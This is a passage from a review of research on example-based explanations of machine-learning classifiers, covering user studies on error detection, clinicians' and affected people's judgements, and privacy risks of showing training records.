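They then tested the display on 60 lay people from their own institution. Each participant judged 30 labels, drawn from a pool of 300 correct and 300 wrong ones. One group of 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and the other group of 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable species.

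| Where the five examples came from | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 90.99% | 22.28% | 54.55% |
| Five most probable species | 79.78% | 49.31% | 64.58% |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted 91% of the right labels and 78% of the wrong ones, so their answers depended little on whether the label was right. With rival species, they accepted 80% of the right labels and 51% of the wrong ones. They caught more errors partly because they were more suspicious of all labels, but they also became better at telling right labels from wrong ones, as the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 13 percentage points to 29.

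The rival examples could still lower accuracy in normal use, where the model in this test is right 88.59% of the time rather than half the time. If people kept accepting and rejecting labels at the same rates, the rival examples would help them catch about three more errors in every hundred birds, but would also lead them to reject about ten more correct labels. Their accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%. That might be worthwhile when missing an error does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct label, as it could in screening for a serious disease. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the display could reduce users' confidence enough to harm urgent decisions.

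Evidence against an answer may also help people judge what language models write. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers to difficult exam questions when they read arguments for and against each answer, compared with 54.2% when they saw the answer alone and 58.0% when they read only supporting arguments. Each group had only 25 people.

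### Marking the parts that match

A program can also mark which details of an example match the query. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare details and show users the matches.

Both start by finding the 50 training images most like the query. They then divide the images into patches and look for matching patches, such as those showing the same part of two birds' heads. They rank the 50 images by how similar the five most important pairs of patches are, and predict the most common class among the top 20. The user sees up to five of these images, with boxes around the matching parts. The examples therefore help determine the prediction, unlike the neighbours in the 2021 experiment, which were found afterwards.

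The researchers tested the displays on ImageNet and on the 200 bird species, with about 60 lay people in each group. Half the labels were wrong. One group saw an ordinary classifier's labels without examples, and another saw the neighbours used by a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. Two groups saw the new classifiers' examples with the boxes hidden. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

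| Classifier and display | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no examples | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| k-nearest-neighbour, whole images | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72 | 64.12 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.87 | 67.64 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56 | 65.72 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.23 | 69.72 |

The clearest comparison is between hidden and visible boxes, because the classifier and the kind of example stay the same. On birds, showing the boxes raised accuracy by about four points, a statistically significant difference for both classifiers. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. People already know how ImageNet categories such as parachutes and goats differ, so they may not need help finding the details that matter.

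Most of the benefit on birds came from catching errors. People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53.45% of wrong labels, compared with 41.22% for people who saw no examples and 33.22% for those who saw plain neighbours. They accepted 85.99% of correct labels, slightly fewer than the 89.87% that people without examples accepted. In one case, all four people who saw plain neighbours accepted a wrong label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's version of the same mistake rejected it.

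Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why CHM-Corr helped. First, its examples were more varied than the plain neighbours, which gave people more chances to notice a mismatch. Second, some of the boxes fell on background or other uninformative parts, which may have made people doubt the label. If the second reason is correct, the display helped because it faithfully showed that the classifier had relied on poor evidence. A post-hoc display with boxes chosen to look sensible would have hidden this.

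In the 2022 experiment on ImageNet, people who saw no examples did best, although neighbours had helped in the 2021 experiment. The two results are hard to compare because everyone judged the same classifier in 2021, while each classifier in 2022 had its own set of pictures and mistakes. Some of the 2022 classifiers may have made mistakes that were easier to spot.

Choosing clearer examples is a simpler way to help non-experts. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* compared ordinary nearest neighbours with ones that represent their class well. With the representative neighbours, the rate of correct judgements rose from 65% to 70% and the rate of mistaken ones fell from 21% to 17%. People also answered faster, averaging 12.9 seconds instead of 15.7.

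### Mistakes that look less wrong

Examples can change how people see an error even when the error is obvious. Ford, Kenny and Keane tested this in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) with a network that reads handwritten digits. In two experiments with 349 people in total, participants saw digits with the network's labels and rated whether each label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half of the conditions included three similar training images found by a twin system. The others included three unrelated digits with their labels, so that the screens looked alike.

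| Labels rated | With similar cases | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong labels, second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Right labels, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

Seeing similar cases made people rate a network's wrong labels as significantly more correct, but didn't significantly change how they rated its right ones. Ford and colleagues think this happened because the examples showed that the network was working consistently from misleading training data, as with the handwritten 6 that a network read as a 0.

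The effect was small, and even with similar cases the average rating for a wrong label stayed below 2. People still recognised the errors, since nearly everyone can read digits. The experiments show that an example can make a mistake seem more excusable, but not that it leads people to accept the mistake. A loan officer might be easier to persuade because they can't see the right answer.

Ford and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels, from 3% to 60% in the first experiment and from 4% to 28% in the second, and asked participants at the end how much they trusted the network. Trust fell once the share of errors passed about 4%. In the first experiment, participants who saw 3% errors rated their confidence in the system at 4.28 out of 5. Similar cases could make people judge a single mistake less harshly, but they made no difference to trust in the network.

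The same group has found this result in related work. In an earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, participants saw 24 right labels and 6 wrong ones. Similar cases again made the wrong labels seem more correct and left trust unchanged. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) reports that the group's 2021 journal article also found that similar cases changed how correct misclassifications seemed to people.

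Kenny, Delaney and Keane then tested whether highlighting strengthens the effect. They showed 163 people a network's labels for ImageNet images, 24 wrong and 8 right. Each came with one similar training image. For half of the wrong labels, boxes marked the part of the labelled image that mattered most to the network and the matching part of the training image. Everyone saw examples, so the study tested only the effect of the boxes.

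The boxes had no general effect, but they seemed to matter for ambiguous pictures. One picture showed a pie decorated with lemons and was labeled "lemon". The box drew attention to the lemons, which made the label easier to defend. The ambiguous pictures in one of the two sets had an average rating of 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

This is weak evidence. The researchers separated the ambiguous pictures only after seeing the ratings, and the relevant set had only four. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.036), which assumes in advance that boxes can only raise the rating. Kenny and colleagues describe the effect as appropriate calibration because the label "lemon" is partly right. That seems fair for the pie, but a higher rating alone doesn't show whether the boxes improved people's calibration or just persuaded them.

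*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), an overview of the field, reports a finding that explanations by rules and by examples often made users rely more on a model's predictions, even incorrect ones, which researchers call over-reliance. The bird experiments found the same pattern. Showing people plain neighbours from the predicted species led them to accept most of the wrong labels.

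### What people bring to the comparison

Examples don't always increase over-reliance. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which examples led to better decisions than feature explanations did. Participants thought aloud while working on two prediction tasks with an AI system's help. Feature explanations did not improve their decisions and made them rely more on the system when it was wrong. With examples, people and the system together did better than either would have done alone.

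In the recordings, participants used their intuitions about the likely answer, about which features should matter, and about what an AI system can't do well. This may explain the result, because an example gives people a whole case to apply those intuitions to. Someone who sees a feature score may simply accept that the feature matters.

This would also help explain why neighbours helped with everyday photographs but not with dog breeds. Most people know what a lorikeet or a cooking pot looks like but have little idea how a Gordon setter's coat differs from a mountain dog's. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked participants before each question whether they knew the class, and estimated that prior knowledge accounted for one to six percentage points of accuracy. That effect is modest, so familiarity is probably only part of the explanation, and the similarity of the classes must matter too.

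### Predicting the model instead of judging it

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether neighbours, or similar cases, help people predict a model's mistakes. Their classifier sorted photographs into baseball and other subjects, mostly other sports. For each photograph, 149 crowd workers said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw that answer.

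All participants first judged 20 photographs without seeing similar ones. For the next 40, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours on a map of the network's latent representations. These neighbours could come from either class, and the program couldn't select them to support the answer participants were trying to predict.

| Block of 20 photographs | Correct predictions without neighbours | Correct predictions with neighbours |
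|---|---|---|
| First (neither group saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The group with neighbours predicted significantly better in the last two blocks. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so a participant could have scored 14 by always predicting that it would be right. Even with neighbours and practice, people did only slightly better than that.

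Participants seem to have used the neighbours. Their predictions improved most on photographs whose neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier assigned, and got worse when few of the neighbours did. People who saw three baseball pictures next to the query probably expected the classifier to label it "baseball". That works as long as the neighbours are a good guide to the classifier. Here they were an imperfect guide, because the researchers had reduced 4,096 numbers per photograph to a two-dimensional map.

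Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at identifying the subjects of the photographs. In the first block, before seeing any neighbours, one group identified the subject correctly 98.9% of the time. With neighbours, its accuracy fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, only 56% of the people who saw neighbours identified the subject correctly, compared with 99% of the others. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the machine did.

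An example that shows how a model classifies a photograph can help people predict the model's label, but it can also weaken the independent judgement they need to correct it. This is a serious drawback when similar cases are used to catch errors, because a person has to know what the picture actually shows to reject a wrong label.

People can predict a model's outputs accurately without understanding its reasons. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people explanations of a simulated AI system that classified invented time series, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The explanations marked which parts of the series mattered, and they were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Fewer people learned to predict the system accurately when the explanations were less correct. But some of those who did predict it accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the system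 used. Someone who predicts a classifier's output from similar cases could easily do the same, since they can copy the class of those cases without knowing why the cases count as similar.

### Feeling that one understands

Similar cases can make people feel that they understand a model, whether or not they can judge or predict it better. *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations for non-technical users, describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people used a website where a program guesses what they are drawing. People who saw similar drawings felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Showing drawings from other categories did not always have this effect, because it exposed the program's limitations and sometimes confused people.

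In the PCNN experiment, the examples that helped people recognise wrong labels came from other classes. A developer who picks the display that users say gives them a better impression of the model could therefore pick the one that helps them catch fewer errors.

Satisfaction is an even less reliable guide. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations make users more satisfied, even if they are poor or incorrect. Researchers who compare a new method only with no explanation will therefore tend to get a favourable result. Ford and colleagues found that similar cases had no significant effect on satisfaction, but their comparison group also saw three labelled digits, which may have looked enough like an explanation to satisfy people just as much.

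Measures of trust can also change with the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment that compared explanations by example with explanations by rule. People trusted the examples more in a proxy task, a simplified exercise that stands in for a real decision, but trusted the rules more when they made the decisions themselves with the AI system's help. Both kinds of explanation improved their performance, with no significant difference between them.

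People also judge their own understanding poorly when an explanation is flawed, so they can't rely on feeling that they understand it to detect the flaw. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants' ratings of their own understanding matched how well they predicted the system only when the explanations were fully correct.

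## How clinicians and people subject to decisions judge examples

Most participants in the experiments on catching errors were lay people with nothing at stake. A doctor shown a similar patient's case may notice, from years of practice, that the other patient had a different operation. A refused loan applicant lacks that experience but knows things about their own life that the bank's file leaves out. Researchers have asked both groups how they judge examples, though mostly in small studies or with imagined decisions.

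### Examples in medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Of these, 37 tested heat maps or other scores for parts of the input, and 11 tested examples, which in this review include similar cases, counterfactuals, prototypes and influential training images. The median study had ten evaluators. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

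Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples produced the most consistently positive results. Heat maps did less well in the better studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that examples work better because they make clinicians compare alternatives, while a heat map only draws their attention to a highlighted area.

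The main support for this conclusion comes from people who were not clinicians. Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 participants to see either counterfactual X-rays or one of two kinds of heat map. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but they were designed for medical non-experts. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were non-experts, yet they include all 118 in their total of 861 clinicians. They also excluded 90 other papers because no healthcare professionals had evaluated the explanations, and the same rule should have excluded this one. Without this study, none of the studies they rated as having a low risk of bias would show an advantage for examples. Radiologists might also judge altered X-rays differently, because they can tell whether an altered lung looks like one a real patient could have.

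The conclusion also depends on how the reviewers sorted the studies. In one small study, six clinicians saw prototypes along with scores for image features, and became more confident in the model's predictions whether these were right or wrong. Ud Din and colleagues list the method, ProtoPNet, as example-based, but discuss this result under heat maps and feature scores. Counting it with the other example-based results would make the evidence on examples more mixed.

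Better evidence about clinicians comes from Cabitza and colleagues (2024), who showed 16 readers similar cases instead of a verdict. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists gained the most. Because readers saw no verdict, they couldn't accept one uncritically, and the cases didn't need to reflect the model's reasons for one. However, a reader may still treat the most common diagnosis among the similar cases as a verdict.

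The same group later showed ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians were more accurate than with an ordinary single prediction, and their trust better matched the system's reliability. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting a system's mistakes, and only these two had positive results. Both also changed how the system presented its advice, so the benefit may have come from withholding or contesting the verdict as much as from the examples. Four of the 51 studies took place in real patient care, and none of them tested examples.

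### Influential patients who did not look comparable

Ten oncologists at a Madrid hospital judged examples much less favourably. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) asked them to think aloud while looking at mock screens from a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The model used the records of 1,348 patients with early-stage disease and was right for 68% of the 200 patients its developers held back for testing.

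Each oncologist saw two patients, one straightforward and one complex. For the straightforward patient, they first saw only a relapse risk of 61%. The researchers then added the explanation, which showed the patient's characteristics beside those of a few "influential" patients from the training data. Seven of the ten oncologists said the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood the method.

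Many of the oncologists thought the score came from comparing their patient with the two to four others on the screen, although the display mentioned a sample of more than 1,000 patients. One said it would be very difficult to predict relapse from such a small sample, which is true and would be a good reason to ignore the score if the model worked that way. The explanation therefore gave these oncologists a false idea of how the model worked, even if every patient on the screen was relevant to the prediction.

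They also disagreed with the choice of patients. For the complex case, one oncologist objected, "We can't compare these patients", because the patients had received different treatment and surgery.

A doctor may not see an influential patient as comparable to the one being assessed, because influence depends on what the model learned from a record. Suppose a patient with a small tumour had an unusual operation and relapsed. The model might have learned from this to treat small tumours as less reassuring, which would raise the risk score of every patient with a small tumour, whatever their operation. An oncologist who compares patients by their treatment would still see no reason to compare this patient with one who had the usual operation.

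The mismatch in Madrid may have had a simpler cause, though. The system's explanation program, ExamplE, chose influential patients with a rule of thumb that samples and filters candidates, rather than by deleting records and retraining. The developers expected the chosen patients to have closely related clinical features, but the program's criteria for a close match may have differed from the oncologists'.

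Some of their complaints applied to the model as much as to the explanation. One oncologist said the entry "cardiopathy" meant almost nothing, since it could stand for a serious heart condition or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat. The model's input contained the same vague entry, so the display was faithful in this respect and gave the oncologist a sound reason to doubt the prediction.

Several participants wanted to know which characteristics mattered most. Others asked for a calculator that would show how the risk changed with different treatments. This would let them make their own counterfactuals, but like the insulin counterfactual in Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example, these would not show whether a treatment would help the patient.

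One oncologist did find the examples clear and said they expressed the differences between the patients well. Four of the ten participants considered the system useful as it stood. Six could not see it fitting into their working day, but four of those six would use it with changes. All ten worked in the same department and saw only two mock screens, and most were speaking a second language. The study therefore shows how examples can confuse experts, but it can't establish how often this happens.

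### Letting pathologists decide what counts as similar

The oncologist who objected to the comparison could not ask for patients who had had the same surgery. By contrast, in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai and colleagues at Google let pathologists refine a search for similar tissue images when the results were similar in the wrong way, for example by moving a slider for a medical concept.

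The pathologists used repeated searches to keep track of how likely a diagnosis was. They also got ideas from the sliders. One said that seeing a slider could remind them to check for luminal flattening (a change in the shape of the space inside a gland), which "would not have come to mind on its own". Another said the tools "helped me think a lot, maybe too much". So many diseases are possible that a pathologist can waste time on an unlikely one.

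A loan officer could use similar controls. A search for borrowers with exactly the applicant's debt would return D, who repaid, and E, who defaulted. A search for borrowers with the same income would return only A, who repaid. The officer would choose and understand the criteria for each search, though neither search would explain why the model refused the loan. The officer would also see how much the results depend on the criteria, which a fixed list of neighbours does not show.

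Pathologists' comments can show that the tools gave them new ideas, but not that their diagnoses improved. Being able to adjust the search could even make some diagnoses worse, because a pathologist who already favours one disease could keep moving the sliders until the search returns images that support that diagnosis.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation, feature scores and if-then rules. The model estimated a hospital patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The 39 participants, who were nurses and physicians, each judged five realistic but synthetic patients, all of whom the model rated as high-risk.

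A program made a counterfactual by replacing some of the patient's measurements with those of another patient from the training data until the risk fell out of the top 5%. One explanation showed that the alert would not have occurred with a slower heart rate and breathing rate, higher blood pressure and less added oxygen.

After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They could also revise their list of the five features that best showed the patient was in danger. The table gives the averages.

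| Measure | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature scores did significantly better than counterfactuals on all four measures, but the gaps in the ratings were only about a fifth of a point. Still, of the 18 participants who wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, 15 included counterfactuals.

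Mertes and colleagues' participants preferred counterfactuals to heat maps, which are a kind of feature score. The two experiments differed in almost every respect, so their results don't necessarily conflict. An altered X-ray may show a lay person what a healthier lung looks like, but nurses and doctors hardly need a counterfactual to know that a patient with calmer breathing and better blood pressure would be in less danger.

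Brown and colleagues relied mainly on clinicians' self-reports and did not test whether the clinicians could recognise wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues report a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output.

Clinicians can also like an explanation that doesn't stop them from accepting mistakes. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians judged predictions about whether Covid-19 patients needed to be in hospital. They saw three kinds of explanation, none of which used similar cases, and liked feature scores best. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions contradicted the hospital's decision. Even if they accepted every prediction that matched, they must have accepted at least 72% of those that didn't. Some of the hospital's decisions may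 have been wrong, but probably not most of them. A preference for feature scores over examples is therefore weak evidence that feature scores are safer.

### Being compared with a stranger

People subject to a decision usually have less power than a doctor to check or overrule it, and they care whether it is fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how explanations affect how fair people judge a decision to be. In every scenario they wrote, a computer decides against someone, by refusing them a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, moving them off an overbooked flight, or freezing their bank account on suspicion of money laundering.

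The researchers wrote explanations in four styles. The table shows how the lender might use each one for the refused applicant.

| Style | What it gives | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each feature counted | Your income counted for you and your debt counted against you |
| Sensitivity | A change that would reverse the decision | With a debt below 20,000 euros, we would have approved you |
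| Case-based | The most similar past case | Borrower C earned 50,000 euros, owed 30,000 and defaulted |
| Demographic | Results for people in the same groups | One in three of our borrowers aged 30 defaulted |

A sensitivity explanation is a counterfactual. Each case-based explanation used a single similar case. In one scenario, Sarah fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. She is 35, has driven for 17 years, covers 800 miles a month and does 20% of her driving at night. The insurer tells her that it based its decision on thousands of similar cases and describes one of them. Claire was 38, had driven for 18 years, covered 850 miles a month with 25% of her trips at night, and had one accident in the following year.

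Binns and colleagues first interviewed 19 people as they worked through such scenarios. Case-based explanations in particular led participants to object that similar people can turn out differently. One said Joel's poor performance didn't mean Jing would also perform badly, because other factors could have affected Joel. Others wanted to know how many past customers the computer had considered.

Some participants rejected the idea of judging people by statistics, however the decision was explained. One of them supplied the phrase "reducing a human being to a percentage" in the paper's title. But one participant approved of telling a refused applicant that a higher income or a smaller loan would have been enough, because this gave him alternatives, which Sarah does not get from Claire's record.

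Two online experiments then measured these reactions. In the larger one, 325 people each saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. They rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person in the case deserved the result. The scenario affected the ratings so much that Binns and colleagues found no clear effect of explanation style.

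In the other experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each explaining the decision in a different style. This time the style affected their judgments. Dodge quotes the finding that participants consistently rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity explanations for fairness of the process and appropriateness of the factors. For loans, case-based explanations also made the refusal seem less deserved.

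A real applicant normally gets one explanation from one bank, as in the larger experiment. So the dislike of similar cases may rarely show up in practice, unless the applicant tries several lenders or hears how another bank explains its refusals. The participants also judged decisions about fictional people. Someone whose own account has been frozen might care much more about the explanation, or find any explanation unfair.

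### Explaining predictions about defendants

Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used a real model and had a program write explanations in the same four styles. This is the reoffending study that Dodge later cited in his argument against similar cases. The model used a public dataset from Broward County, Florida, that is known for racial bias, and its predictions were correct about 67% of the time.

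They recruited 160 online workers in the United States and gave each one a single style of explanation. For each of six defendants, participants read a description, made their own prediction, and then saw the model's prediction with its explanation. They rated how fairly the software had made the prediction, from 1 to 7, and gave their reasons.

The case-based explanations were more informative than Claire's story because they gave the number of past defendants with exactly the same features and how many of them reoffended. One explanation read: "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)". If no past defendant matched exactly, the explanation described the nearest neighbour.

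The "identical" defendants were identical only in the five features the model used: race, age, seriousness of the charge, number of earlier convictions and whether the person had a juvenile record. The data grouped these into broad categories, giving 200 possible combinations for 4,222 training cases, or about 21 people per combination. Two "identical" defendants could differ in everything else, including how recently they had last committed a crime, and one participant complained that the model lacked this information.

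In this study, case-based explanations were rated lower than input-influence explanations (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08), but both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. They appeared only after Dodge and colleagues accounted for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race. The results are therefore less decisive than Dodge's later description of case-based explanations as the worst of the four.

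In explaining their judgments, some participants said, correctly, that the past cases showed little about how the algorithm reached its prediction. Others thought there were too few matching defendants, or that too few of them supported the prediction. One considered it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals" when little more than half of them had reoffended. Nearly all the participants who questioned the data itself had seen case-based or demographic explanations, the two styles that show what happened to people in the past.

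### Whether a low fairness rating is a mistake

The participant who complained about the 22 defendants was right about the numbers. If 12 of the 22 reoffended, the true rate among such people could plausibly be from about a third to about three quarters. But the model had learned from all 4,222 cases, not only those 22. The participant may have made the same mistake as the oncologists, who thought a relapse score came only from the few patients they could see.

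Even so, it was reasonable to doubt a model that was wrong about one defendant in three. An input influence explanation showed feature weights as rows of plus and minus signs, but not how often people with those features had reoffended. All four styles explained the same predictions, so a higher rating for one style can't mean that its predictions were fairer. Feature weights may have scored better because they gave people less reason to doubt the model.

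For eight of the defendants in Dodge and colleagues' study, changing only their race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others. The gap was larger with sensitivity explanations than with input influence explanations (p = 0.02), and probably also larger with case-based explanations (p = 0.07).

A case-based explanation can make participants suspicious here without mentioning race as a cause. If race alone can reverse the prediction, the defendant must be close to the decision boundary, where the matching defendants tend to be evenly split. Participants would see weak support for the prediction and rate it lower. They would be right to do so, but they wouldn't know what was wrong. A sensitivity explanation reveals the problem by showing that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white. This lowered ratings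 only among people who thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral factor.

Claire's story deserves a low rating for a different reason. One accident involving one similar driver is almost no evidence of Sarah's risk. The higher premium may still be justified, so the low rating should apply to the explanation and not the premium. The insurer could improve the explanation by giving the number of similar drivers and the share who had accidents. Dodge and colleagues' program gave such figures for defendants, and participants objected that the numbers were too small. People may well rate an explanation lower when it shows how weak the evidence is than when it is vague.

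Some people think it is wrong to judge a person by what others have done, and no improvement in the numbers would satisfy them. Their moral objection applies to any model trained on past cases, but a case-based explanation makes the comparison obvious by pointing to a stranger, while a list of feature weights hides it. A lender that replaced similar cases with feature weights to get better fairness ratings would still be judging applicants by other people's records. If its customers reacted like Dodge and colleagues' participants, they would also be less likely to notice the decisions that depended on race.

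## Personal data in examples and selective choice of examples

In Binns and colleagues' scenario, an insurer explains Sarah's premium by describing Claire's age, mileage and accident. Claire is fictional, but an insurer that used real customers would be giving Sarah another person's driving record. The insurer also chooses which customer to describe, and it could pick one who makes the premium look reasonable.

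### Why removing the name may not be enough

The lender's files contain no names. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "If only you had owed 15,000 euros, we would have approved you", and adds that this comes from a real borrower's file. Only the debt differs, so the applicant can work out that the borrower is also 30 and also earns 40,000 euros. The applicant has a colleague of that age and salary who once mentioned borrowing from this lender. If no other borrower fits the description, the applicant now knows that the colleague owed 15,000 euros.

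Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack. They divide a record into three parts. Identifiers, such as a name or phone number, identify one person directly, so organisations remove them. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, gender and city, are facts that others can find out and that may identify someone when combined. Private attributes are facts the person wants to keep confidential. In the example of the colleague, age and salary are quasi-identifiers and the debt is a private attribute.

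Goethals's (2024) thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, cites an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of US citizens. In the thesis's example, a bank refuses credit to Lisa, a 21-year-old in Brussels, and tells her she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned 10,000 dollars more. With these changes, Lisa's details describe a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns 60,000 dollars. Fiona is the only one of the ten people in the training data with that age, gender and city, so Lisa learns Fiona's income.

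The attack assumes that Lisa can look up the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the data, for example on a voter list. She would also have to know who is in the data, and few bank customers know that. The attack is more realistic between people who know each other, such as colleagues or former partners.

### How much of the training data examples disclose

Sometimes the mere presence of a person's record in the training data is sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on heart patients, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they are a heart patient. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a person's record was in the training data.

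In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) tried such attacks on models trained on half of the records in a dataset, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the program showed nearest neighbours, the attack was right every time, because a person in the training data is their own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, and the program returns their record. When the program took counterfactuals from the training data, the attack was more than 60% accurate in every test.

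Müssener and colleagues tested the attack only on nearest neighbours, but they say prototypes are open to it too. Prototypes probably expose far fewer people. A bank that shows everyone the same ten prototypes discloses ten files out of 60,000. Criticisms are riskier for the people they describe, because an unusual record is easier to recognise.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) measured how often influential examples reveal training records. They asked for an explanation of the model's output on each training record and checked whether the record itself was among the five most influential examples. This happened for 24% of records in a set of dog and fish pictures, 63% in a set of hospital patients and 21% in a set of census records used to predict income. When the explanation showed only the most influential example, the rates fell to 16%,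 33% and 10%. Unlike most membership attacks, this one produces no false alarms, because the explanation contains the actual record.

Some groups were much more exposed than others:

| Group | Share of the dataset | Records that appeared in their own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All hospital patients | 100% | 63% |
| Patients aged up to ten | 0.2% | 100% |
| Everyone in the income data | 100% | 21% |
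| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| People aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

With 2,000 patients in each training set, 0.2% is only about four children. Koh and Liang had used the same hospital data when they traced a model's errors to four young patients. An engineer can find such a problem because those children's records strongly influence the model, but the same influence causes the explanation to display their records.

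The last two rows show that a small group isn't always more exposed. Almost nobody under 20 in the income data earned more than 50,000 dollars, so the model could predict their income from their age, and no single young person had much influence. Exposure seems to depend on how unusual a record is for the model, and the records of minority members are often unusual in that sense. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

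They also tried to recover whole training sets by sending many queries, each based on earlier answers. They recovered 99.4% of the dog and fish pictures, as latent representations, but only 4.6% of the income records and 4.0% of the hospital records. The method can find at most about as many records as the data has features, and the pictures had 2,048 features, while the income data had 104 and the hospital data 127. A second method recovered somewhat more of the income and hospital data, but many records never appeared in any explanation. In the picture data, one image appeared in the explanations of about 1,069 of the 1,800 training images, so the risk is concentrated in a few records.

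These were simple models with small training sets. As the training set grew, the share of records that appeared in their own explanations fell slowly, but the number of people exposed rose.

### What privacy defences cost

An operator can avoid showing anyone's record by inventing a case. A lender can truthfully say that its model would approve an applicant who earns 40,000 euros and owes 19,000, even if no such applicant exists. Invented cases work well as counterfactuals, although they may be unrealistic. They work less well as similar cases. B and C are worth showing to a loan officer because they defaulted, and an invented borrower has neither repaid nor defaulted. Influential examples can't be invented, because only a record in the training data can have influenced the training.

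Even invented counterfactuals can disclose information about the training data. Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, note that realistic counterfactuals resemble synthetic data, which organisations often use in place of real records. They adapted attacks on synthetic data and could infer whether a record was in the training data from a set of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model. Goethals adds that some programs that generate counterfactuals start from a real record and change it only slightly, or return it unchanged.

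A second defence is to merge a real case with others like it. Goethals and colleagues use a standard called k-anonymity, which requires each description to fit at least k people. In the example, the program merges Fiona's case with that of Gina, who is 27 and also lives in Antwerp. Lisa now hears that she would have got the loan if she were three to six years older, lived in Antwerp and earned 60,000 dollars. That description could refer to Fiona, Gina or a third woman, Ingrid.

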